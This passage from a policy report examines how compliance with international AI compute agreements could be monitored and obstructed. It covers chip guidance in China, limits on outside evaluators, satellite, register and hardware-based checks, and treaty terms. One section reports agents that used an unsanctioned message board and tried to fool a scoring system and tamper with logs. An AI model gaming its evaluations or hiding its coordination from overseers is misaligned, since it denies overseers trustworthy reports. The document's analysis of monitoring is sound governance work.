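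Beijing has pushed Chinese companies the other way, mostly through unpublished instructions. Bloomberg News reported in August 2025 that officials had urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, especially for government work. A month later, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips, and that some unfinished ones had to remove foreign chips already installed. In January 2026, Reuters reported that customs officials had orders not to let Nvidia's H200 in, and then that Beijing had approved some purchases, with conditions still being worked out.

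These reports relied on anonymous sources, and a company may exaggerate or misunderstand an instruction. But several outlets described similar guidance to different companies over several months. American companies also reported unpublished buying rules in the US-China Business Council's 2026 survey, which adds some support. There is less to report about American AI models because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in mainland China, so Chinese officials have less reason to discourage their use.

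China has given one reason in public, which is security. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security weaknesses in the H20, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any back doors. China also wants to build up its own chip industry and depend less on licences that Washington can withdraw. All three motives are plausible, and China may have more than one.

This guidance may have broken China's 2001 promise to enforce only published trade measures, as well as WTO rules against import restrictions, though neither concerns training compute. The guidance could count as a restriction under the test from the Japanese microchip case because Chinese technology companies have a strong reason to comply: they need their regulators' goodwill for many other approvals. China could reply that the companies chose domestic chips themselves, or invoke national security. The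 United States would be poorly placed to complain, since its own 15% condition may also conflict with trade rules and it spent years restricting sales of the same kind of chip.

Whatever its purpose, the guidance also affects compute reporting. American sales records and export licences give outsiders some idea of how many advanced chips Chinese developers own. If those developers switch to chips that Chinese companies design and make, foreign governments will have fewer records to check a Chinese declaration against.

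### What developers let outsiders examine

AI companies can also restrict outside evaluators without government involvement. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could remove information from the report, but METR stated that, apart from cases it pointed out, OpenAI had cut nothing important to the conclusions.

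OpenAI also set the period the investigation would cover, 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI evidently did not keep damaging evidence about that week from the investigators, who found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that some had spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheating, including by trying to tamper with logs. But OpenAI chose the week, whereas the American audit regulator insisted on choosing its own cases in China. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for outside experts to have much broader access after serious incidents, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

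Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing its intellectual property with them. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email, but that she had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

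OpenAI said its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It added that they did so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers. An OpenAI research leader replied in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

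Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, perhaps to protect its secrets or the privacy of its staff, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. METR declined to comment. The reason OpenAI gave Wang was unrelated to METR. The three cases may have been separate, or the reasons may have been pretexts, as the researchers believe.

The dismissals could make outside evaluation harder even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators very little. The three, who were hardly neutral observers, warned that their former colleagues were already less willing to speak. None of them has said that a government was involved, so no state would be responsible under the rules on attribution, but an auditor would still have learned less from the interviews.

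The US government's own testers have also become less open. The Commerce Department's small centre for assessing AI models is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), two anonymous former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began to ask why. Critics fear that officials could change or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that closer contact with the president might bring more influence and money to the centre, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, and there is no public evidence that the centre has altered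 a result.

In September the White House turned to the companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a plan built on internal controls and independent audits. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

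Each developer may choose its own auditor, who needs no government licence, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. The Institute, which generally favours light regulation, welcomes this flexibility. It also thinks the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. But the Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit their evaluators' access or stop using them. An auditor is not fully independent if the developer hires it, sets the terms of its access and can replace it. A company could keep its public promise by hiring an auditor before the deadline, but still refuse to show that auditor how much compute its last model used.

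## How can compliance be monitored when the host state can obstruct it?

A developer could not replace an international inspectorate the way it can replace an auditor it has hired. But the host state could still delay the inspectors by holding up their visas or keeping their equipment at customs. How much it could interfere depends on the monitoring method. Other governments can photograph a data centre from orbit without permission, but they can't count the chips inside unless the host state lets somebody in. Checks built into hardware need consent early, when companies make the chips or install monitoring devices.

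*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, November 2024) estimates how long dozens of methods would take to design and introduce. The table gives some of these estimates and adds the informal obstruction to which each method seems most exposed.

| Method | Consent needed from the host state | Technical feasibility and time needed | Likely informal obstruction |
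|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | High, under 1 year | Very little |
| Register of chip owners and locations | Some | High, under 1 year | Pressure on local sellers and owners not to answer questions |
| Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes | Much | High, under 1 year | Pressure on staff |
| Continuous monitoring of data-centre entrances | Much | High, under 2 years | Delayed visas, vetoed inspectors, equipment held at customs |
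| Locating chips by signal delay | Early | High, 2–4 years | Slow approval of the software or network connection |
| Re-running parts of a declared training run | Early, and again for each check | Medium, 1–5 years | A local partner who demands a copy of the records |
| Tamper-proof monitoring devices attached to chips | Early | Medium, 2–5 years | A compulsory local installer |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures. They also assume political will comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, an assumption they call very optimistic. A "high" rating means that no major technical obstacle remains, but the host state could still block inspections by refusing visas.

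### What outsiders can see

A large data centre is easiest to recognise from above by its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can be and still be recognised this way. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd on a fairly small building. A site with the equivalent of 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. That was a single test with public images, and intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that deliberately hid a site would make the task harder.

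Satellite imagery alone isn't enough to enforce the EU's main threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100s can reach that total in about a month, and a site with 1,000, which a satellite would probably miss, can reach it in about ten months. Imagery would help more with a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, because a run of that size would keep about 320,000 H100s busy for 90 days.

Sales and production records can reveal chips that satellites miss. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, so inspectors could follow new chips from a handful of factories. Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work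 could trace many of the rest, which would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

Host states can do little to obstruct satellite monitoring, but they can interfere with records. Chips often pass through distributors and small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) says it may be impractical to follow them through foreign companies' books without the foreign government's cooperation. An official could advise a reseller not to answer letters from abroad. Electricity records have the same weakness because they belong to the local utility.

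Even complete records would show only how much computing a country could do. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying and hacking could let a state reliably and continuously track the computations in a rival's data centres. Intelligence agencies may still catch a particular lie, but Baker and colleagues point out that third parties find such evidence hard to check.

### What inspectors can learn on site

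The simplest on-site check starts with a register. The host state lists its data centres and the chips in each, and inspectors look for a random sample of the serial numbers. Suppose 5% of the chips listed at a site are gone. If inspectors choose 60 serial numbers at random, the chance that at least one belongs to a missing chip is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

Inspecting a sample of chips works only if inspectors can reach every chip in the sample. If an escort closes a hall for electrical repairs, and the missing chips are supposed to be in that hall, the inspectors will find nothing wrong in the rooms they see.

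*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site visits by inspectors as usable now. It cites Barnett and colleagues, who see no technological hurdles, and Wasil and colleagues, who think physical inspections need some more research but no breakthrough. Visits take a lot of labour, however, and inspectors see only what is there on the day. Cameras and guarded entrances can cover the time between visits. According to work by Brundage and colleagues, which the paper also cites, the most demanding audits, with short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

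Someone can also stage what inspectors see. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the men allegedly used non-working replica servers in place of equipment already sent to China, and one of them posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that companies name their representatives in advance and that inspectors confirm the machines run. A compulsory local partner would make such deception easier, because more people would have a plausible reason to be present.

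Two of their other proposals don't require a visa. In a video walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the data centre while an auditor abroad chooses the route and gives unexpected instructions, partly to expose AI-generated footage. They rate this as moderately effective, and rate random return requests higher. In a return request, the owner of a chip chosen by serial number must send it to a nearby embassy or other approved office within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so the burden should be small. But both methods were designed to enforce American export controls, and their targets are companies that want more American chips. An obstructive host government could have its customs officers hold the parcel and its telecoms regulator interrupt the video.

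Interviews and whistleblower programmes depend on many people working on a large model. Meta credited 529 contributors on Llama 3, and Google credited 1,254 on its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest asking employees to compare the developer's declarations with what they know from their own work. An engineer who has never heard of the declared training run, or who remembers a much larger one, could reveal a false declaration without knowing the whole plan.

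The host state may put pressure on staff, and ordinary encrypted messages may not protect someone whose computer or office it is watching. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that relevant employees regularly visit a building that the inspectors control, with every visit lasting the same time so that nobody can identify a whistleblower. They admit that a state might still avoid exposure by using a small, loyal and closely watched team, which could become more practical as AI takes over more of the engineering.

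### Checks built into hardware

Monitors can check a chip's location by timing its replies to a server whose position is known. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key to show that no other chip sent it.

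Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a version of this, and Avellar and Grunewald list it among the methods that could be in use within about a year. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years, probably because they assume a stronger opponent. A modest improvement in security may be enough to catch smugglers, but a government that physically holds a chip might be able to extract its key.

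Location does not show what a chip has computed. For that, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows that known, permitted work used up so much of its chips' time that too little remains for a hidden training run. For example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. Suppose inspectors can confirm how the operator used 20.5 million of them. Even at the full speed of 10^15 operations per second, the remaining 1.1 million could produce at most

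C = 1.1 million × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is below a threshold of 10^25, so this data centre could not have hidden a reportable run. Three data centres with the same gap could have hidden one together, if a developer can split a training run between them. Inspectors would therefore need to add up the unexplained time across all the data centres in a country.

Confirming how chips were used is the hard part. The operator could keep detailed records of each training run, and inspectors could re-run short segments on computers they trust to see whether the results match. Devices outside the chips could measure power use or intercept the data that chips exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a cluster and the outside world, without needing a processor that both sides trust. The recording would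 only supply evidence for later checks, and it would not reveal undeclared chips.

Harack and colleagues think that some external devices could be ready after several months of focused work, but they expect a full system for checking data-centre computations to take years. That longer estimate brings them closer to Baker and colleagues, who stress that the most powerful network taps would require companies to redesign hardware close to the chips, and that precise measurement might need millions of sensors.

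A host state would find informal obstruction easiest before monitoring begins. Its ministry could spend a year certifying the monitoring devices as safe, or insist that a local company install and service them. That company might then learn how the devices work or gain access to a foreign developer's servers. Meanwhile, older chips would keep running unmonitored. Once the devices are working, quiet obstruction becomes harder because somebody has to cut a connection or open a sealed case. The data will show when this happened, although the operator may still blame a power failure.

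### Detecting pressure on the monitoring

Most technical proposals aim to detect breaches of the compute rule itself, such as hidden training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, although they acknowledge that these may stop a scheme before technical limits do. An inspectorate would also have to detect interference with its own work. It should report interference separately from breaches, because either can happen without the other. Iraq obstructed inspectors although it did not have the weapons they were looking for, and a state could hide a training run while treating inspectors politely.

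The cheapest tool would be an access log that records when inspectors asked for a visa, a file or access to a room, when they got it, what reason officials gave for any delay, and when cameras or sensors stopped. It would be most useful if both sides signed each entry at the time, so that the host state could not later dispute the dates. Inspectors could use the log to check whether delays clustered around the largest training runs, though it would not prove why an official was slow.

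The inspectorate could publish refusal rates from these logs. Suppose host states normally refuse 5% of inspectors' visas, and one state refuses 8 out of 40. If each application independently carried the usual risk, eight or more refusals would occur by chance less than once in a thousand cases. But an AI inspectorate might send only three specialists to a country in a year. Even if the country treated them normally, there would be a 14% chance that at least one was refused, so a single refusal would be weak evidence of obstruction.

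Refusal rates also don't measure delays. A ministry that never answers applications has a refusal rate of zero. The inspectorate would also need to publish waiting times and count any request still open after a fixed period as unmet. Even then, the host state in the power-permit case would have a perfect record, because the auditors got their visas and the pressure fell on the developer.

A whistleblower channel is more likely to uncover that kind of pressure, if inspectors ask about it. The programme that Baker and colleagues describe covers false declarations and undeclared computing. It could add a question about whether anyone had made a permit depend on technology or on keeping auditors out. But the local manager may be the only person who heard the demand, so officials could easily guess who reported it. Financial rewards might not help much, because Baker and colleagues suggest guarding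 against false claims by paying only for independently confirmable allegations, and an oral demand rarely leaves evidence to confirm it.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues address governments' reluctance to accuse a state with a powerful ally. They propose a network that would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, along with measurements that companies volunteer. Certain anomalies would automatically trigger an on-site inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation.

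It is hard to decide which anomalies justify an inspection. Suppose the network checks 500 large data centres every month, and 1% of the checks on innocent sites raise an alarm. That makes 60 false alarms a year. If one real violation occurs each year and the network has an 80% chance of catching it, only about one alarm in 75 will be genuine. Inspectors who followed up every alarm would soon exhaust their budget and the patience of host states. A higher threshold for raising an alarm would produce fewer false alarms but miss more violations.

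Automatic triggers also depend on data that a host state can influence. Its utility may stop sending electricity figures, or its companies may stop volunteering measurements after informal pressure from the ministry. The network would therefore have to treat missing data as an anomaly. A trigger can require an inspection without a political vote, but the inspectors still need the host state to let them into the country.

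Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then examine the suspicious site or group of employees more intensively, and then seek access to more sensitive material. In an extreme case, they could demand that the operator turn off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. This sequence suits an unexplained gap in a power record, because the host state can resolve it quickly by producing the missing data. It works less well against delay, since a host state can take weeks over each stage. Only the shutdown would discourage delay, because the operator would lose the use of those chips until the investigation ended, but an honest operator would suffer the same loss.

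### Checks that answer only yes or no

A host state can often defend a delay by saying that inspectors might steal secrets. Checks that reveal only whether a developer complied would weaken that excuse, and Harack and colleagues describe how such a check could work.

During training, hardware in the developer's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the program, the data and the model. The code does not reveal the material, but any material substituted later will not match it. The developer then sends the material in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both sides have built, inspected and secured. Software there checks that the material matches the commitment, runs the agreed test, such as adding up the operations in the training run, and gives the inspectors only the result.

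A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. A million answers would contain at most 125 kilobytes, while the weights of Llama 3 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, so inspectors could not reconstruct the model from the answers. But a single answer might still be sensitive. For instance, a rival might learn from it whether a model can break into a certain kind of computer system. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the length of the answers.

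A bare "no" would also leave inspectors unable to tell a cheat from an honest developer who counted some operations twice. They could ask for more detail, but Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could reveal an important algorithm. The check also cannot find chips or training runs that the developer never declared. Checking whether a model is dangerous is much harder than counting operations, and the result is only as reliable as the test. MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 update on Scher and Thiergart's work from their own institute, found that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

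Some of the technology exists. Certain leading chips offer "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden from the other party while a program processes it, but this protection may not withstand an attack by a determined state. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a data centre both sides could trust would take one to six years.

The neutral data centre would prevent the official in the power-permit case, or the local partner, from using the audit to get the developer's source code and weights, but either could still demand them from the developer directly.

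### Could anyone verify China's commitments?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, thinks monitoring China is hopeless. In September 2026, a week before Xi Jinping was due in Washington, he told Fox News that China had already rejected slowing the development of the most advanced AI. He argued that the United States had been able to check the Soviet Union's commitments. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

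The technical reports partly support Sacks, because the hardware checks they describe still need a lot of development. A promise to slow down, which he was discussing, would be especially hard to verify because inspectors would have to show that no forbidden training was taking place anywhere in China.

But Sacks was wrong to dismiss every commitment. Other governments can already look for China's largest data centres by satellite, and with Chinese consent inspectors could begin counting chips and interviewing staff within about a year. Governments could then check China's declarations of large data centres fairly well, but its declarations of individual training runs much less well. The five years of work that Harack and colleagues envisage could close much of that gap.

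The Soviet comparison also weakens his argument, because much of the checking he had in mind depended on Soviet consent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that, under the 1987 missile treaty, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

Sacks's argument is strongest as a claim that Beijing would refuse such consent, or would give it and then obstruct monitoring. The technical reports can't refute that, because they assume that governments want an agreement to work. Neither country's rules yet give independent evaluators continuing access to AI labs. Consent would have to be mutual, and before the summit a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that Washington must first show that its safety rules bind its own companies.

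In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the United States and China's planned system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operating, and that they still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Such a system is much easier to set up than compliance monitoring because it needs no inspectors, visas or new hardware.

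## Which treaty terms would make the commitments harder to hollow out?

In the power-permit case, the developer's home state would probably lose before a tribunal even with a recording of the official's demand, because the treaty does not forbid officials from asking for source code. Negotiators could add a sentence forbidding such requests, but the home state would still have to prove that the official made the demand, and the host state would need a reason to care about losing. Trade, labour and arms-control agreements already contain terms that might help with both problems, though few of those terms have been used against a government determined to evade them.

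### Banning unwritten conditions

The WTO's subsidy agreement forbids subsidies that depend "in law or in fact" on exports. Without "in fact", a government could delete the export condition from its rules and keep paying only exporters. An AI treaty could use the same phrase for building permits, power connections and visas. A complainant could then cite the pattern of who got a permit and when as evidence, even if no rule mentioned technology.

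The Phase One agreement between the United States and China comes closer to covering oral pressure, since it bans pressure applied "formally or informally". It also forbids either government to press foreign companies to use local technology. According to USTR's *Phase One Agreement Technology Transfer Fact Sheet*, American companies had come under pressure to give technology to Chinese partners so that it would qualify as local. The EU's unratified investment agreement with China says that neither side may "otherwise interfere" with technology transfer between companies. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Forced Technology Transfer Provisions in the CAI and the US-China Phase One* (2021) suggested that courts could read those words fairly broadly. They might cover an official who never makes a demand but hints to a local firm that it should make one. They might also cover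 much ordinary regulation, which is a reason for governments to resist them.

Experts disagreed about how much the Phase One wording added. In Caixin Global's *Trade Deal Doesn't Do Much to Extend WTO Tech Transfer Commitments* (2020), Zhu Huan of the Cato Institute said the extra detail could help in a dispute, but it was hard to tell what was new. A Cato Institute commentary (2020) a month later described the list of forbidden conditions as potentially effective. Nixon Peabody's *Phase 1 of the trade deal* (2020) called the agreed steps "very amorphous". The word "informally" makes clear that an oral demand can be a breach, but it doesn't help anyone show that an official made one, and Phase One has no tribunal that could decide.

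A treaty should also define whose conduct counts. USTR reads Phase One as covering unwritten acts by officials and by local governments, but that is one party's interpretation, so an AI treaty should state explicitly that it covers them. Private go-betweens are harder to cover. Article 1.4 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in the text published by the World Trade Institute, requires each government to ensure that anyone to whom it delegates official powers respects the agreement. That would cover a private utility that allocates grid connections on the state's behalf, but not a local partner firm with no official powers. An AI treaty would therefore have to add anyone who acts at an official's request, and proving a violation would still require evidence of that request.

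A blanket ban on trading market access for technology has a drawback for poorer countries. Qin argues that the trade can benefit both sides when a country is far behind, but becomes unfair once the country's firms can compete with foreign ones. Qin would therefore classify countries by income and capacity for innovation, and ban the practice only in the more advanced ones. An AI treaty could avoid this objection by protecting only the code, weights and records that auditors may need to see. Host states could still openly require a data-centre operator to train local engineers, for example.

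### Deadlines and missing records

A treaty can count a request as refused if it isn't answered by a set date, so that nobody has to prove why the answer is late. The American export checks described earlier work roughly this way, with a 60-day limit. Under the USMCA's faster procedure for labour rights, the United States can complain that a particular Mexican factory is denying its workers the right to organise, and Mexico then has ten days to say whether it will review the complaint. If Mexico declines, the United States can ask for a panel. According to Capitol Releases, a witness named Gottwald told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the mechanism was "an incredible advance in labor enforcement", but that delays in arbitration had limited its effectiveness.

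Short deadlines also catch honest governments. Suppose an audit needs six visas and customs clearances, and a busy ministry decides 95% of such requests within 30 days. If the delays are independent, the chance that at least one decision is late is

1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26%.

With a 60-day deadline that the ministry meets 99% of the time, the chance falls to about 6%. But 60 days is long enough for the 10,000-chip data centre in the earlier example to complete two reportable training runs.

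Negotiators could deal with this by setting two dates. The operator would have to keep all its logs and leave any monitoring equipment running from the day the auditors make their request. The host state would face a penalty only after 60 days. Even if the auditors arrived late, they would find the records intact.

The commitments are even harder to hollow out if auditors don't need a new approval for each visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states receive a list of inspectors and have 30 days to reject names in writing. Inspectors they don't reject count as accepted, and the state must then issue them visas valid for at least two years. Syria's refusal of a visa to one expert shows that a government can ignore such a rule, but it would have to do so deliberately.

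Adverse inference helps when the host state controls the evidence. Under the WTO's subsidy agreement, panels should draw adverse inferences when a party does not cooperate in gathering information about certain subsidies. After Iraq, negotiators have good reason to keep the inference narrow. If a ministry withholds its grid records, a panel might assume that the grid had spare capacity, but it should not assume that the country is hiding a training run.

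The earlier model of obstruction shows why this restraint matters. Let w be the chance that an honest state wrongly loses a case. Because honesty also carries a risk, a penalty deters obstruction only if

L × (p × q − w) > g.

With L at 50 and g at 10, the penalty deters obstruction only if p × q exceeds w by more than 0.2. Oral pressure fell below that threshold, with p × q at 0.12 and w at 0.1. Suppose that deadlines and adverse inferences raise q from 0.2 to 0.6, which brings p × q to 0.36. If w stays at 0.1, the expected extra loss from obstructing is 13, which is more than g, so the government complies. If the same rules also double w to 0.2, the expected extra loss is only 8, and the government is better off obstructing.

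### Complaints and the choice of auditors

Companies in China and Argentina would not give evidence openly because they feared retaliation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has unusually strong protections for individuals. It protects employees, contractors, suppliers and their families by cancelling confidentiality agreements that would silence them, offering them asylum, and making retaliation a breach of the treaty. But it also lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews with inspectors, supposedly to prevent misconduct, and a researcher with something to report might say very little under that oversight.

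Anonymity does little to protect a developer that complains if only four developers operate in the country. The inspectorate could instead review every permit application for a large data centre that officials have refused or left undecided for 60 days. An inquiry would then not reveal that anyone had complained. But host states would have to show foreigners many permit files from cases where officials had done nothing wrong, and some states would refuse.

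Under MIRI's draft, inspectors for a challenge inspection need the approval of both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection, so either can stall by rejecting names. At the WTO, if the parties to a dispute can't agree on panellists within 20 days, either may ask the director-general, who then has ten days to appoint them. An AI inspectorate could draw auditors by lot from a list vetted in advance, with a fixed number of objections for each side. The list would be short, since few people understand the newest models, and many of those who do have worked for a developer that competes with the one under audit.

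The treaty also has to limit what auditors take away. In Phase One, China promised to demand only the technical information its regulators need and to keep what companies submit confidential. An AI treaty could go further by keeping weights and source code on the developer's premises and letting auditors remove only their results. Privacy-preserving checks would make this easier. But nobody else could repeat the audit later unless the developer had to keep a sealed copy of what the auditors saw.

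MIRI's draft treaty has conflicting rules on sharing information. Inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement, but the treaty's technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. That would reassure both governments that the body was hiding nothing from them, but a developer in France or South Korea would have reason to worry that its audit file would end up with two foreign intelligence services.

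### Source-code clauses

Some trade agreements already protect companies against demands for source code. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, bars governments from requiring access to a foreign company's source code, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition for the "import, distribution, sale or use" of its software. But a regulator or court may require the company to preserve its code and make it available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

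The article would do little for the developer in the power-permit case, because the official wanted code in return for electricity, not for permission to import or sell software. The article may not cover weights either. The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps", which does not fit a set of several hundred billion numbers well.

Newer American agreements have broader wording. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) compares ten of them, with partners including Malaysia, Indonesia, Argentina and Taiwan. It was published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies. No partner may require American companies to hand over source code "or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business in its territory. That would rule out demanding source code in exchange for a power permit, and the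 ban probably covers model weights too.

Bangladesh's agreement, however, bans only involuntary transfers, so a government could argue that a company which signed a licence had consented. Malaysia's agreement allows it to require access to software used in critical infrastructure, and a government could easily describe a large data centre that way. The technology-transfer duties bind the partner countries but not the United States. Each agreement takes effect only after both sides have completed their domestic procedures.

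These clauses could also obstruct real audits. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) warned that auditors need source code for essential checks and proposed revising the clauses. Irion (2022) examined how the clauses limit a government's ability to require independent audits of algorithms. In *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, Kushe (2026) found that the agreement allows access only in connection with enforcement. Kushe argues that regulators also need to assess models before release and monitor them afterwards.

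In July 2026 two Democratic members of the US Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Jan Schakowsky, made a similar complaint about the USMCA. They wrote that it stops governments from requiring companies to hand over code unless an investigation is already open, and that technology lobbyists wanted to extend that protection to model weights (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, 2026).

This reading of the exception is too narrow, because the exception also mentions inspections and examinations, neither of which requires suspicion of wrongdoing. A regulator could probably satisfy it by naming one model and setting out one audit, as the European Commission does when it requests access under Article 92 of the AI Act, but a rule requiring every developer to file its code before release would probably not qualify.

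For an international agreement, the more serious problem is that the exception covers only a regulator or court "of a Party", and an international inspectorate is neither. A host state that required a developer to open its code to the inspectorate's auditors might breach its trade agreement, and a state that wanted to keep them out would have a credible legal excuse. The AI treaty should therefore state that giving its auditors access is not a forbidden transfer. That term would bind only the countries that had joined the AI treaty, so their other trade partners would need to agree to the same change.

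The USMCA is open to renegotiation. The United States refused on 1 July 2026 to extend it in its current form, so the three countries will review it every year until it expires in 2036, unless they agree to extend it first. The Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) warns that the United States could use the reviews to press for concessions on digital trade. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* lists a side letter on source code and model weights as one possible change, but reports finding no detailed American or Mexican proposal on digital trade. A side letter that protected weights without an exception for treaty auditors would make honest audits harder.

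### Market access as a penalty

A ban on demanding technology transfers does little to restrain a government that expects no penalty for breaking it. The threat to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges worked because those listings were valuable. An AI treaty could similarly put violators' access to foreign markets at risk.

The best-known precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these limits by showing that it met the treaty's standards. Every UN member eventually joined. The trade limits were probably one reason, but industry had also developed substitutes, and a fund helped poorer countries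 pay for the change.

The protocol also shows why AI services are harder to control. Inspectors can test a refrigerator for the banned chemicals. The members also considered restricting goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as some electronics, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. An AI model used over the internet is like those electronics, because its answers don't show whether the developer declared the compute used to train it.

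Certifying a country would remove the need to test each product. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls and a "black list" of the worst. Its standards are not a treaty, but banks become wary of customers in listed countries. Kida and Paetzold, writing for the International Monetary Fund in 2021, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

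*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) draws on the FATF and on aviation and shipping regulators to propose an international organisation that would certify whether a country's AI regulation meets agreed standards. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries advanced chips. Certification would make the host state responsible for the whole system, including its permit office. Companies that wanted to export would have reason to press their own government to meet the standards.

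Certification could backfire in the power-permit case, though. If the developer's complaint led the host state to lose its certificate, the developer would lose export markets along with everyone else there, so it would have a good reason to keep quiet.

A narrower penalty would avoid this. The USMCA's labour procedure allows penalties on goods from the offending factory. An AI treaty could likewise ban products from the local firm that received the stolen source code, and withdraw the country's certificate only for repeated or serious obstruction. The ban would matter only if the firm hoped to sell abroad, and investigators would have to recognise the stolen code in its products.

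### The penalties in MIRI's draft

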